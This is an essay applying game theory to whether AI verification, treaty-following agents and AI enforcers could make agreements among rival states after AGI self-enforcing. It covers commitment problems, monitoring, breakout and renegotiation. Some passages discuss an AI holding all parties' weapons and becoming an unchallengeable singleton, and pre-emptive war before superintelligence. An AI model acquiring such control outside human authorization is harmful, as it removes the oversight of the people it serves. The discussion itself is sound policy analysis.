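# Could AI verification and commitment devices make agreements after AGI enforce themselves?

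## What a self-enforcing agreement is and what AI is said to add

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because keeping it serves its interests better than breaking it, with no outside authority to compel anyone. Treaties between great powers have to be more or less self-enforcing, since no higher authority can police the states that sign them. In the study of such treaties, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its obligations, and enforcement means what the other parties do to a violator, or whatever makes violation impossible.

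Some writers expect that rival states with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could make agreements about weapons, territory or AI itself that hold without a world government. Such agreements would settle much of the post-AGI order, meaning the lasting arrangement of power and rules among states and perhaps AI systems. Whether these writers are right depends first on why agreements fail now.

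### Why states break agreements they would rather keep

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states have agreed to cap some weapon, and each decides in secret whether to keep the cap or cheat. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cheat, they are back in an arms race and each gets 1. A state that cheats while the other keeps the cap gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument.

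| Payoffs (A, B) | B keeps the cap | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B keeps the cap, State A gets 5 by cheating instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating instead of 0. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both cheat and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither state is malicious or confused. A penalty that reduced a cheat's payoff by more than 2 would lead both states to keep the cap, because cheating would then bring less than 3, but it is hard to find someone to impose it.

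War raises the same difficulty in a sharper form. As Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the puzzle, fighting is costly, so there should nearly always be some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to a war over them. Why do they not find it? Fearon gave two main answers. (He allowed a third, stakes that nobody can divide, but found it less compelling.)

One answer is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight, and the Tsar's advisers made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not simply tell them how strong it was, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

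Fearon's other explanation is commitment problems, which can make states fail to keep the peace even if they know everything about each other. He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation in many dilemmas, as the folk theorem for repeated games shows, but it doesn't help the gunslingers because one who is killed can't play another round.

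The condition for this failure is simple to write down. Let f be state A's chance of winning a war if it strikes first and s its chance if it strikes second, and let a and b be the two sides' costs of war as shares of what is at stake. Then no self-enforcing peace exists if

f − s > a + b.

If f is 0.7, s is 0.4 and each side's cost is 0.1, state A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.6 of the stake, and B only if it gets at least 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the stake satisfies both. Fearon doubted that history offers many cases in which the advantage of striking first is enough by itself to rule out a deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about that advantage, he did not find them reasoning that one side would attack however they settled their disputes. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the set of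 deals that could hold, and so make other disputes more dangerous.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism under Fearon's several cases: a large and rapid shift in power. Take two states that share a stream of benefits worth B in total. Write M₁(t) and M₂(t) for what each could secure by fighting at time t, and δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period relative to this one. State 1 is weak now and will be stronger next period. To buy peace it can hand over all of this period's benefits, but it cannot credibly promise to accept, later on, less than it could then take by force. Bargaining therefore breaks down when

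δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in what state 1 can take. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the whole after each side has what it could get by fighting. When the growth exceeds the surplus, state 2 attacks before state 1 gets stronger. In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and state 1's chance of victory is about to rise by Δ. If state 2 is patient enough, it prefers war now when Δ(1 − d) > d. A rise of a little over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, but no rise is large enough if war would destroy half of them.

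The arrival of AGI could itself be such a shift, which is a problem for any hope that AI will calm great-power rivalry. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state achieves superintelligence.

Powell also warned that better knowledge of an adversary can show that there is no deal worth having. In the usual models, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. But Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

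### Commitment devices

A commitment device is anything that penalizes or prevents going back on a promise or a threat. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described the tactic as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In his example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, so he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept the lower price or lose the sale. Schelling recognized that this device can fail, because the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

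The buyer uses his commitment to pressure the seller. A promise, by contrast, is a commitment to one's partner, and an agreement needs one whenever it leaves any incentive to cheat. Schelling remarks that corporations count the right to be sued among their privileges, because nobody would lend to a company that could not bind itself to repay. Where no court will hear the case, the parties may have to remove the incentive to cheat instead. He suggests, for example, that two countries that want to keep soldiers off an island may have to make the island useless.

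Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments, only a collection of methods that are uncertain and only sometimes available. Much of what writers now hope for from AI is that simple, universal method. It would work as well for threats as for promises, and Schelling noted the danger that two parties might commit to incompatible positions at the same time.

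### Seeing a violation, being able to answer it, and wanting to

The ability to detect cheating on a treaty may not deter it, though discussions of treaties tend to assume that it will. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, distinguished the two in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). He examined the case of a violator whom the risk of detection will deter only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He developed the point in a *Foreign Affairs* article the next year, which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

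To answer a violation, the injured state needs evidence of it and a weapon, sanction or programme of its own that would hurt the violator or cancel its gain. It also needs to act within the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point after which answering it no longer helps. A violation meant to win a decisive advantage before the others can respond is called breakout.

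Even a government that can respond to a violation may not want to. Iklé expected that an injured government might prefer to protect long-term policies that looked more promising than a fight over a violation that had already happened. He also doubted that restoring the old military balance would deter anyone, since a violator could expect to end up, at worst, no worse off than before the treaty. To deter violations, he argued, the injured side had to go further and accept both a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms race. Roberts, writing forty years later, added that governments are less willing to act when a treaty has many members. Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, because its cheating did not threaten them. He also observed that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American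 evidence than to act on it.

With the payoffs above, cheating against a partner who keeps the cap gains 2, so to deter it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of it being imposed must exceed 2. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations and the injured states respond to 30% of those caught. The penalty must then exceed about 7.4. Perfect inspection would lower that threshold only to about 6.7, while doubling the chance of a response would lower it to 3.7. These percentages are invented, but in real treaties too, better inspection adds little deterrence when the injured states are often unwilling to respond.

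### Four claims for AI

Proponents make four separate claims, and they bear on different parts of this problem.

The most modest claim concerns inspection. A state that opens its laboratories to prove compliance also exposes its secrets, a problem Japan faced in 1904. *Freeing Thucydides*, a short essay whose author labels it speculative, argues that the world lacks an enforcer that can, among other things, "safely receive and verify private information". For arms control, that would mean an inspector that sees everything but reports only whether the state has complied. The essay proposes that AI systems could inspect each other's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), hold weights in joint custody, or train a successor together. It concedes that weights alone do not reveal how a model will behave, that one party could sabotage a shared successor, and that every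 means of verification must itself be verified. It replies that verification only has to be good enough for the agreement, and that people have managed with much cruder tools.

A second claim is that AI systems could prove their intentions by showing their code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, traces the idea to several writers. Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 studied games in which programs read one another before acting, and Wei Dai proposed that AI systems whose goals take a compact mathematical form could merge those goals into one. The survey casts doubt on the idea because today's systems are produced by training on a vast scale, and nobody can work out their intentions by reading them, as one might with a short program. It compares them with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers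 have mapped the worm's wiring but still mostly do not understand it. Later systems might redesign themselves to be readable, but an inspector who reads only the code would still miss anything a system had altered in its surroundings beforehand.

The third claim is that AI could make promises binding. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that states deploy AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. It calls this a "verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism", provided it proves technically and legally feasible. The reasoning is that if machines do most of a state's work, a promise built into them covers most of what the state can do.

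The boldest claim is that an AI could be relied on to punish violations. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for discretion, because once the forbidden act has happened, both sides have reason to look for a way out of the penalty. The hope is that an AI in charge of the penalty would not look for one. *Freeing Thucydides* credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end Thucydides traps, the rivalries in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can. The essay argues that an AI with control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, and that no human institution can offer such guarantees. It grants that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also press the parties to negotiate. A commenter on the essay objected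 that the fear of losing could equally become intolerable and lead to war. Powell's condition gives that objection some support, since pressure to negotiate does not help a state whose promises nobody can believe.

### Incentives, or an enforcer no party can resist

The words "self-enforcing" and "self-executing" cover two different arrangements. In an agreement kept by incentives, every party can still break it, but refrains because the others would retaliate and it would lose more than it could gain. The agreement fails if the others lose the ability or the will to retaliate. In an agreement kept by an irresistible enforcer, the parties have given some other body more force than any of them can oppose, so the agreement does not depend on anyone continuing to prefer it. In the prisoner's dilemma, incentives lower the payoff for cheating from 5 to less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, while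 an irresistible enforcer removes the option of cheating.

Automatic punishment could in principle belong to either arrangement. An AI that merely cut off trade with a violator would be changing the incentives. *Freeing Thucydides* describes an irresistible enforcer, an AI that holds the weapons of all the parties. States in the essay give up hard power for whatever they can get in return, and they end under a singleton, a single body with control that no rival can challenge. The essay's precedent is the American states, which handed their hard power to a new federal government. This is an intelligible way to make promises hold, but it is hard to see how it avoids a world government. *Commitment and credibility* similarly distinguishes an overseer that only checks whether commitments are sincere from one that punishes defectors. It leaves the punishing overseer mostly aside because a world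 that has one no longer contains several independent powers in any meaningful sense.

States would also have to build an irresistible enforcer before they could rely on it. Until it controls the weapons, they remain in a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that hands over fewer weapons than it promised may gain by doing so. Transferring weapons also shifts power rapidly and on a large scale, which is when Powell expects bargains to fail. So incentives would have to sustain the agreement at least until the transfer was complete, whatever enforced it afterwards.

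Treaty-following agents are harder to classify. The state that agrees to the treaty also owns the agents, and nothing in their design stops it from running other agents that don't follow the treaty. If it could do so undetected, or without a response from the other parties, it would be back to choosing between 3 and 5.

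## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: when detection and retaliation are enough

A state that gets a payoff of 3 for keeping a weapons cap and 5 for cheating will cheat if it chooses only once. But rival states usually face the choice again every year, and a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation in every later year. That loss can outweigh the gain of 2, but only if the state cares enough about the future and the other side discovers the cheating while it can still respond.

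### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, the central result on repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. For two states with a weapons cap, the floor is 1, because each can always get at least that much by cheating.

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved a version that needs only a simple threat. Everyone cooperates until someone deviates, and from then on everyone plays as they would in a single round. For the two states, one violation would start a permanent arms race. The threat is credible because a state that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

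This threat supports only outcomes that every player prefers to the single-round result. Other outcomes need harsher punishments, which may also hurt the punisher, who then needs a reason to carry them out. Earlier theorists proposed threatening anyone who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that failure, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that this can break down when players discount the future. In one of their examples, the punisher suffers more than the violator, so each further threat must last longer than the one it supports, but losses in the distant future count for too little to make up the difference. In their simpler method for two players, each side responds to a violation by holding the other to its floor for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to cooperating.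 If either player deviates during the punishment, the count restarts.

Larger groups need one more condition, because players must be able to punish one member without hurting everyone equally. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which this is impossible because all the players always receive the same payoff. Their theorem for larger groups covers games in which the punishers can later receive a small reward that the violator does not share.

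The theorem also assumes that the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose a treaty expires after ten years and both states know that nothing will follow it. In the tenth year neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both expect this in the ninth year, so they know that complying won't secure cooperation in the tenth, and they cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

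Yet people often do cooperate in long games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might be "crazy" and, for example, keep a bargain until someone breaks it, even when this is against their interest. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that even a very small chance of such a player can support cooperation for most of a long game. But they could support any other outcome the folk theorem allows by assuming a different kind of craziness, so the explanation predicts little unless we know which kind the players suspect in each other.

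### How long a violation can stay hidden

The payoffs for the weapons cap show how much patience an agreement needs. (These payoffs are invented, and the calculations with them are illustrations, not published findings.) Suppose that each state keeps the cap as long as the other has kept it, and answers a violation by racing forever. Keeping the cap brings 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap is at least as good if

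δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the cheat's gain in the year of the violation, and the denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls once retaliation begins. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/2. Its players can only cheat in every round below 1/2, but permanent cooperation is already possible at 1/2.

A threshold of 1/2 can be hard to meet because the discount factor depends on whether the relationship will last as well as on patience. If a government values next year at 95% of this year but sees a 50% chance that war or collapse will end the relationship first, its effective discount factor is 0.475, and it will cheat. The threshold also depends on how much retaliation would hurt the cheater. If each year of an arms race were worth 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.8, so a government that expects to do nearly as well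 in a race as under the cap is much harder to deter.

Retaliation doesn't have to last forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheater loses the equivalent of 1.8 from one year of racing, slightly less than it gained by cheating, but 3.4 from two years. A short punishment also hurts the punisher less, although Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that parties who can renegotiate may call off any punishment that hurts them both.

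So far, the states have had perfect monitoring, meaning that each sees the other's past actions at once and without error. Suppose instead that a violation goes unanswered for k years. The cheat collects 5 in each of those years and 1 in every year after that, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six years and 0.48 for a lag of seven. The injured state must therefore find the violation and respond within six years. A year spent arguing over the evidence weakens deterrence as much as a year of concealment, because both delay retaliation by the same amount. Still, inspectors far worse than any that AI might provide could meet a six-year deadline.

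### Violations that win outright

The six-year allowance holds only if the victim can still retaliate. A state that can no longer retaliate is in much the same position as the loser in Fearon's gunfight.

Suppose, then, that a violation stays hidden for one year and at the end of it brings outright victory with probability q. Victory ends the game and is worth 10 a year from then on. If the attempt fails, the other side retaliates and both get 1 a year. (Assume also that an open race offers neither side another chance to win.) Cheating is now worth

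5 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [10q + (1 − q)],

and keeping the cap is at least as good only if

q ≤ (4δ − 2)/(9δ).

At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, cooperation fails if the chance of victory (q) is more than about 0.20. Greater patience raises this limit only slightly, to 2/9 (about 0.22) as δ approaches 1, because a more patient state gives more weight to the future gains from victory as well as to the punishment. Compared with keeping the cap, winning brings the state 7 more each year and failing brings it 2 less, so a very patient state gains by cheating whenever 7q exceeds 2(1 − q). Even a state that values the future as highly as the present may therefore cheat, whereas in the ordinary repeated game any state will cooperate if it is patient enough.

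Whether a state cheats depends heavily on how much victory is worth. If victory were worth 100 a year instead of 10, even a perfectly patient state would cheat for a little over a 2% chance of winning.

A longer lag lowers the highest chance of victory that cooperation can survive. With a lag of k years, δᵏ replaces δ in the formula. If the discount factor is still 0.9 and the prize is still 10, the limit falls as follows.

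| Years before retaliation | Highest chance of victory |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

A violator with more time would probably also have a better chance of winning, so the two effects compound. Suppose the violator has a 3% chance of winning in each month it goes undetected. The injured state must then respond within seven months, whereas it could have taken six years if there were no risk of a decisive win. If the monthly chance is 6%, the injured state must respond within three months.

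*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a related test to agreements on AI development. In its simple model of a race between two blocs, the most stable agreement is likely to be the one under which defecting first would raise a bloc's chance of winning the least. According to the paper, an agreement based on verification would probably do well by this test because it would make a large lead harder to build, but only if the verification can be designed to address the risks that led to the agreement. The paper adds that such an agreement can look less stable at first, because a state could defect from it more suddenly.

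### When the evidence is noisy

In practice, evidence of a violation is often ambiguous. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that has to police itself while demand is uncertain. When the price falls, a member may have secretly sold more than its share, or customers may have bought less.

A weapons cap can have the same problem. Suppose both states can see an alarm that goes off in 90% of the years in which one of them cheats and in 5% of the years in which neither does. With a discount factor of 0.9, two years of racing after each alarm is enough to deter cheating. The states then average about 2.84 a year, a little less than the 3 they would get without false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, they need three years of racing after each alarm, and the average falls to about 2.34. Neither state ever cheats in this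 example. They race after an alarm even though both can infer that it was probably false, because if a state forgave every alarm, its rival could cheat without facing retaliation.

How well an alarm deters cheating depends on how much more often it goes off for states that cheat than for states that comply. An alarm that went off equally often for both would deter nobody, however sensitive it was.

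Knowing who cheated also helps. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to cases in which the players see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of signals. If a sensor detects a forbidden test but cannot tell whose it was, the parties can only punish everyone, so every mistaken punishment hurts them all. If the sensor can tell the parties' tests apart, the suspect can make concessions to the other side, and a mistake then transfers value between the parties without destroying it.

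Better public evidence never makes the best available agreement worse in this setting. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of payoffs the players can sustain expands as their signal improves. He counted one signal as better than another if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain that players with a sharper signal can always agree to act only on a blurred version of it, so they lose nothing by having it.

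Worse monitoring also makes an agreement more vulnerable to mistakes about patience. Governments do not know each other's discount factors (the weight each gives to future payoffs), and may not know their own. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies which outcomes players can sustain if their strategies must not depend on the exact discount factor. Many outcomes meet this requirement under perfect monitoring. It rules out relatively more when signals are noisy but public, and more again when each player receives its own noisy signals, because cooperation then relies more on players choosing at random. A player will randomize only if it is indifferent between its options, and a small change in the discount factor can destroy that indifference.

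### When better information helps the cheat

Kandori's result applies to information that everyone shares. But states also learn things privately, through satellites, spies and intercepted messages, and no treaty can make them ignore what they learn. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when some information is private, extra information can make cooperation harder.

They separate three effects of transparency on a cartel. It helps members detect cheating and coordinate their prices with market conditions, but it also helps a member who wants to cheat choose how and when to do it. They retell a story about two sellers who can each bring either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows what the weather will be, they can settle on one bringing ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each earns half of the monopoly profit on average. If a forecaster tells them the weather in advance, both bring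 whatever will be in demand and split a smaller profit.

Their theorem concerns firms that agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Under its main assumptions, a firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, and it can set its prices there without knowing conditions elsewhere. More information about rivals therefore doesn't help firms detect violations or comply with the agreement. It only makes violations more profitable, so the more of it firms have, the more patient they must be for the agreement to hold.

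In one of their examples, which has ten firms, a firm that sees only total industry sales must guess the demand in most of the markets it might invade. It therefore either charges too little where demand is strong or fails to undercut the rival where demand is weak. If demand in each market has a 90% chance of staying the same, then by their formulas the firm can gain at most about 10.4 from cheating for one period. It could gain about 12.7 if it saw every rival's prices and sales.

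Some cartels have limited what their members could see in this way. In the isostatic graphite cartel, according to Sugaya and Wolitzky, the firms passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so they learned the total without learning any rival's share. Members of the plasterboard, copper-tube and low-density polyethylene cartels sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only aggregates. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) studies a detected bidding ring that kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared defection. A member that wanted to steal the contract had to guess how low to bid and, as Kawai and colleagues point out, risked losing the auction even after defecting.

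This gives treaty inspectors another reason, besides protecting secrets, to report only whether a state has complied. Details of a rival's defences or research schedule would help a government decide when to break out of the treaty. But the theorem assumes that violations are always visible, and arms inspectors struggle to detect them. When Sugaya and Wolitzky drop that assumption, they find that an intermediate amount of transparency can be best. They also cite conditions, from their other papers, under which full transparency is best.

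Faster reporting can also make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of greater patience, more frequent moves and faster reports. All three have the same effect if monitoring is perfect. If it is imperfect, greater patience still helps, but the other two can make cooperation harder when the players are already very patient.

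Suppose that inspectors test each state monthly, and that compliant states fail 10% of the tests while cheating states fail 50%. If a single failure starts an arms race, a state that complies all year still has a 72% chance of starting one. If the race starts only after five failures in a year, that chance drops to about 0.4%, while a state that cheats all year still has an 81% chance of being caught. But if the inspectors publish each result immediately, a state with no failures by the end of September can cheat for the rest of the year without risk, because it can no longer reach five. Publishing all twelve results together at the end of the year would prevent this, but waiting would be safe only if no violation could be decisive within the year.

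Too much secrecy can also undermine cooperation. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, considered signals that satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical standard under which one participant's behaviour hardly changes the probability of anything that others observe. If the standard is strict enough for a given discount factor, players behave in every round almost as they would if they were playing only once. The paper mainly applies this result to games with many players, where one player's conduct is easily lost in the total. In a treaty between two powers, each side's conduct may remain visible, but a privacy filter that hid violations along with everything else would have the same effect. The graphite cartel could tolerate its calculator's secrecy because the firms had also divided up the market, and intrusions into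 a home market are relatively easy to see.

An AI intermediary could in principle make this selection, sharing information that deters cheating and withholding information that helps it. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026) studies an algorithm that observes demand or cost conditions and reveals only what maximizes colluding firms' profits. Its best policy is to report conditions up to a threshold and, above that, to report only that they exceed it. The algorithm in this model serves the whole cartel, whereas rival governments would first have to agree on an intermediary they both trust.

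### Faster inspection and faster breakout

AI could improve the conditions that concern evidence. If it found violations in months instead of years, the cheat would have less time to profit, and automated analysis might also shorten arguments about what the evidence means. Fewer errors would also help. In the shared alarm example, cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% raises the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.84. Better attribution would let the parties target punishment at the violator. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that verification and enforcement can reduce the chance that an adversary defects, and so the chance that it gains a decisive advantage.

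AI could also make breakout faster, so inspection would have to speed up just to keep deterrence about where it was. If AI doubled a violator's monthly chance of victory from 3% to 6%, inspectors would have three months to detect a violation instead of seven. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem, in which growing compute shortens the time available to answer a secret advance. Victory may also become more valuable. A government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently supreme may value victory at closer to 100 than 10, and better detection will then deter it only if its chance of success is very small.

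Shifts in power undermine cooperation in a different way, because the folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game every round. Suppose both states can see that in ten years one of them will be so far ahead in AI that it would gain more from an arms race than from the cap. Retaliation will no longer deter it then, so both know roughly when the cap will end. Cooperation can unravel from that last round back to the present, even if every violation is detected immediately. The weaker state could try to prevent this by offering better terms as its rival grows stronger, but it would then face Powell's commitment problem.

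## Many stable orders, and punishments that are negotiated away

Fast detection and reliable retaliation can keep patient states to an agreement, but they do not determine which agreement the states choose. According to the folk theorem, almost any division of the gains can last if both states expect it to. The theorem also assumes that states will carry out punishments, but governments that can negotiate a treaty can also negotiate their way out of punishing a violation.

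### Three arrangements that could all last

In the running example, both states can keep the weapons cap and get 3 a year each if their discount factor is at least 1/2.

Suppose instead that the treaty lets State A exceed the cap every second year, while State B must always stay within it. A then averages 4 a year and B averages 1.5. B would prefer equal terms, but an arms race would give it only 1. If A would respond to any violation with a permanent arms race, B will comply as long as its discount factor is at least about 0.84. The most lopsided treaties that very patient states could sustain give A almost 4.33 a year and B barely more than 1.

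A permanent arms race is stable too, and it requires no patience from the parties. So a post-AGI order could enforce itself and still be unfair, or bad for everyone in it.

Better monitoring usually makes more arrangements stable without favouring any of them. At a discount factor of 0.9, the equal treaty survives even if violations go unanswered for six years, but the lopsided one survives a delay of only two. Inspectors who cut the delay from five years to one would make the lopsided treaty stable and leave the other arrangements as stable as before. A state strong enough to dictate terms could then insist on a treaty that would previously have collapsed.

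### Holding out for terms that will last

States that could sustain several agreements must first settle on one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argued that nearly every attempt at international cooperation begins with this problem. It also argued that patience, which makes agreements easier to enforce, can make them harder to reach.

In his model, two states must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. One deal gives state 1 a share x of the yearly benefits and the other gives it a smaller share y. State 2 gets the rest. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one of them concedes, and until then they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. If neither concedes immediately, the average wait in years is

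(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5, so a state does 20% better by winning the dispute than by conceding. With a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year. With a rate of 2%, the same formula gives five years.

Patient states wait longer because they put more value on the years when they would enjoy the better deal. They also lose less by conceding tomorrow instead of today. When Fearon made the states uncertain about each other's costs, the state that suffered less from having no agreement held out longer and got its way. In this model, power determines which stable agreement the states adopt.

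Fearon suggested that the early Cold War arms race was a contest of this kind. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s because it expected the inspectors to spy. An inspector that could not leak secrets might have answered that objection, but the Americans also had a reason to hold out. In June 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Satellites later made it possible to monitor missiles without inspectors on the ground, but negotiators still had to argue over which missiles to count. Fearon judges that such questions delayed the SALT I agreement of 1972 more than fears of cheating did.

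Fearon acknowledged that the model has limits. If states can offer compromises and know each other's costs, they may settle immediately, though uncertainty can bring the delay back. When several states negotiate, one that holds out also risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon did not test the effect of patience systematically because leaders' discount rates are hard to measure.

A treaty that AI would enforce for decades gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. How long they would hold out depends on how much they think delay would hurt them. If both governments believed that an AI race might destroy them, c₁ and c₂ would be large and the wait in the model would be short. A government that expected to win the race would see much less reason to hurry.

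### Why the parties may forgive a violation

Suppose the states settle on the equal treaty, and A then violates it. The punishment under the treaty is a permanent arms race, which would give each state 1 a year. B could propose that they overlook the violation and return to the cap, and A has reason to agree because each would then get 3 a year. But if A expects this offer, the threat of an arms race no longer deters it, because it can take 5 this year and return to 3 the next.

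Farrell and Maskin point out that the usual reasoning is inconsistent, because players who believe that cooperation can last have no reason to abandon it forever after one of them cheats once. They therefore add a condition to the usual requirement that no player would gain by departing from the agreement alone. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes, after any history, a future that both players like less than the one it prescribes after some other history. The threat of a permanent race fails this test, because the same treaty prescribes something better for both states as long as nobody has cheated. Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same condition and called it internal consistency.

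The condition is weak because it compares an agreement only with itself. Two states that race every year, whatever happens, meet it because their strategies never prescribe anything better. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both players at any point. Among patient states, this rules out the permanent arms race, since they could sustain the cap instead. It does not help them choose between the equal treaty and the one that gives A 4 and B 1.5, because switching from either to the other would leave one state worse off.

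### Penance

A punishment is likely to survive renegotiation if the injured state would lose by cancelling it. In the weapons example, the violator, A, could do penance by keeping to the cap while the victim, B, exceeds it, after which both states return to compliance. During the penance A gets 0 and B gets 5. A would like B to forgive it, but B would then get only 3. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows with punishments that benefit the punisher.

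For penance to work, A must prefer complying to cheating and then doing penance. Suppose the penance lasts one year. Over the year of the violation and the year after it, compliance is worth 3 + 3δ to A. Cheating brings 5 and then 0. After that the payoffs are the same, so A complies if

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

A must also be willing to do the penance after cheating. If it accepts, it gets 0 this year and 3 the next. If it cheats again, it gets 1 this year, because B is exceeding the cap too, and the penance starts over, so it gets 0 the next year. A accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, so a discount factor of 1/3 is enough. One year of penance therefore works if δ is at least 2/3.

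Two years of penance would deter cheating at a lower discount factor, but A would be less willing to accept them. It would get 0 for two years before getting 3 again, while refusing would bring 1 immediately and delay the return to compliance by a year. A accepts if 3δ² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.58.

| Years of penance | δ needed to deter cheating | δ needed to accept penance |
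|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The higher figure in each row is the patience required, so two years requires the least of the three. All three require more than the 1/2 that was enough when nobody could renegotiate. More complicated schedules can eliminate the difference. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme showed that in the prisoner's dilemma the possibility of renegotiation need not raise the required patience at all.

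They also note that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual. Penance works there because one action both hurts the violator and rewards the victim. Suppose B has dismantled its weapons programme and would have to spend 2.5 to restart it. Punishing A would then bring B only 2.5 in that year, less than the 3 it would get by forgiving, so the threat fails again. The same problem arises with trade sanctions that cost the injured state more than they bring it.

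In general, Farrell and Maskin require a punishment that leaves the violator worse off than under the agreement, even if the violator responds as well as it can, and leaves the punisher at least as well off as before. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms that compete on price can share the monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. In another, a variant of stone-paper-scissors, the players can sustain nothing better than what they would get in a single round.

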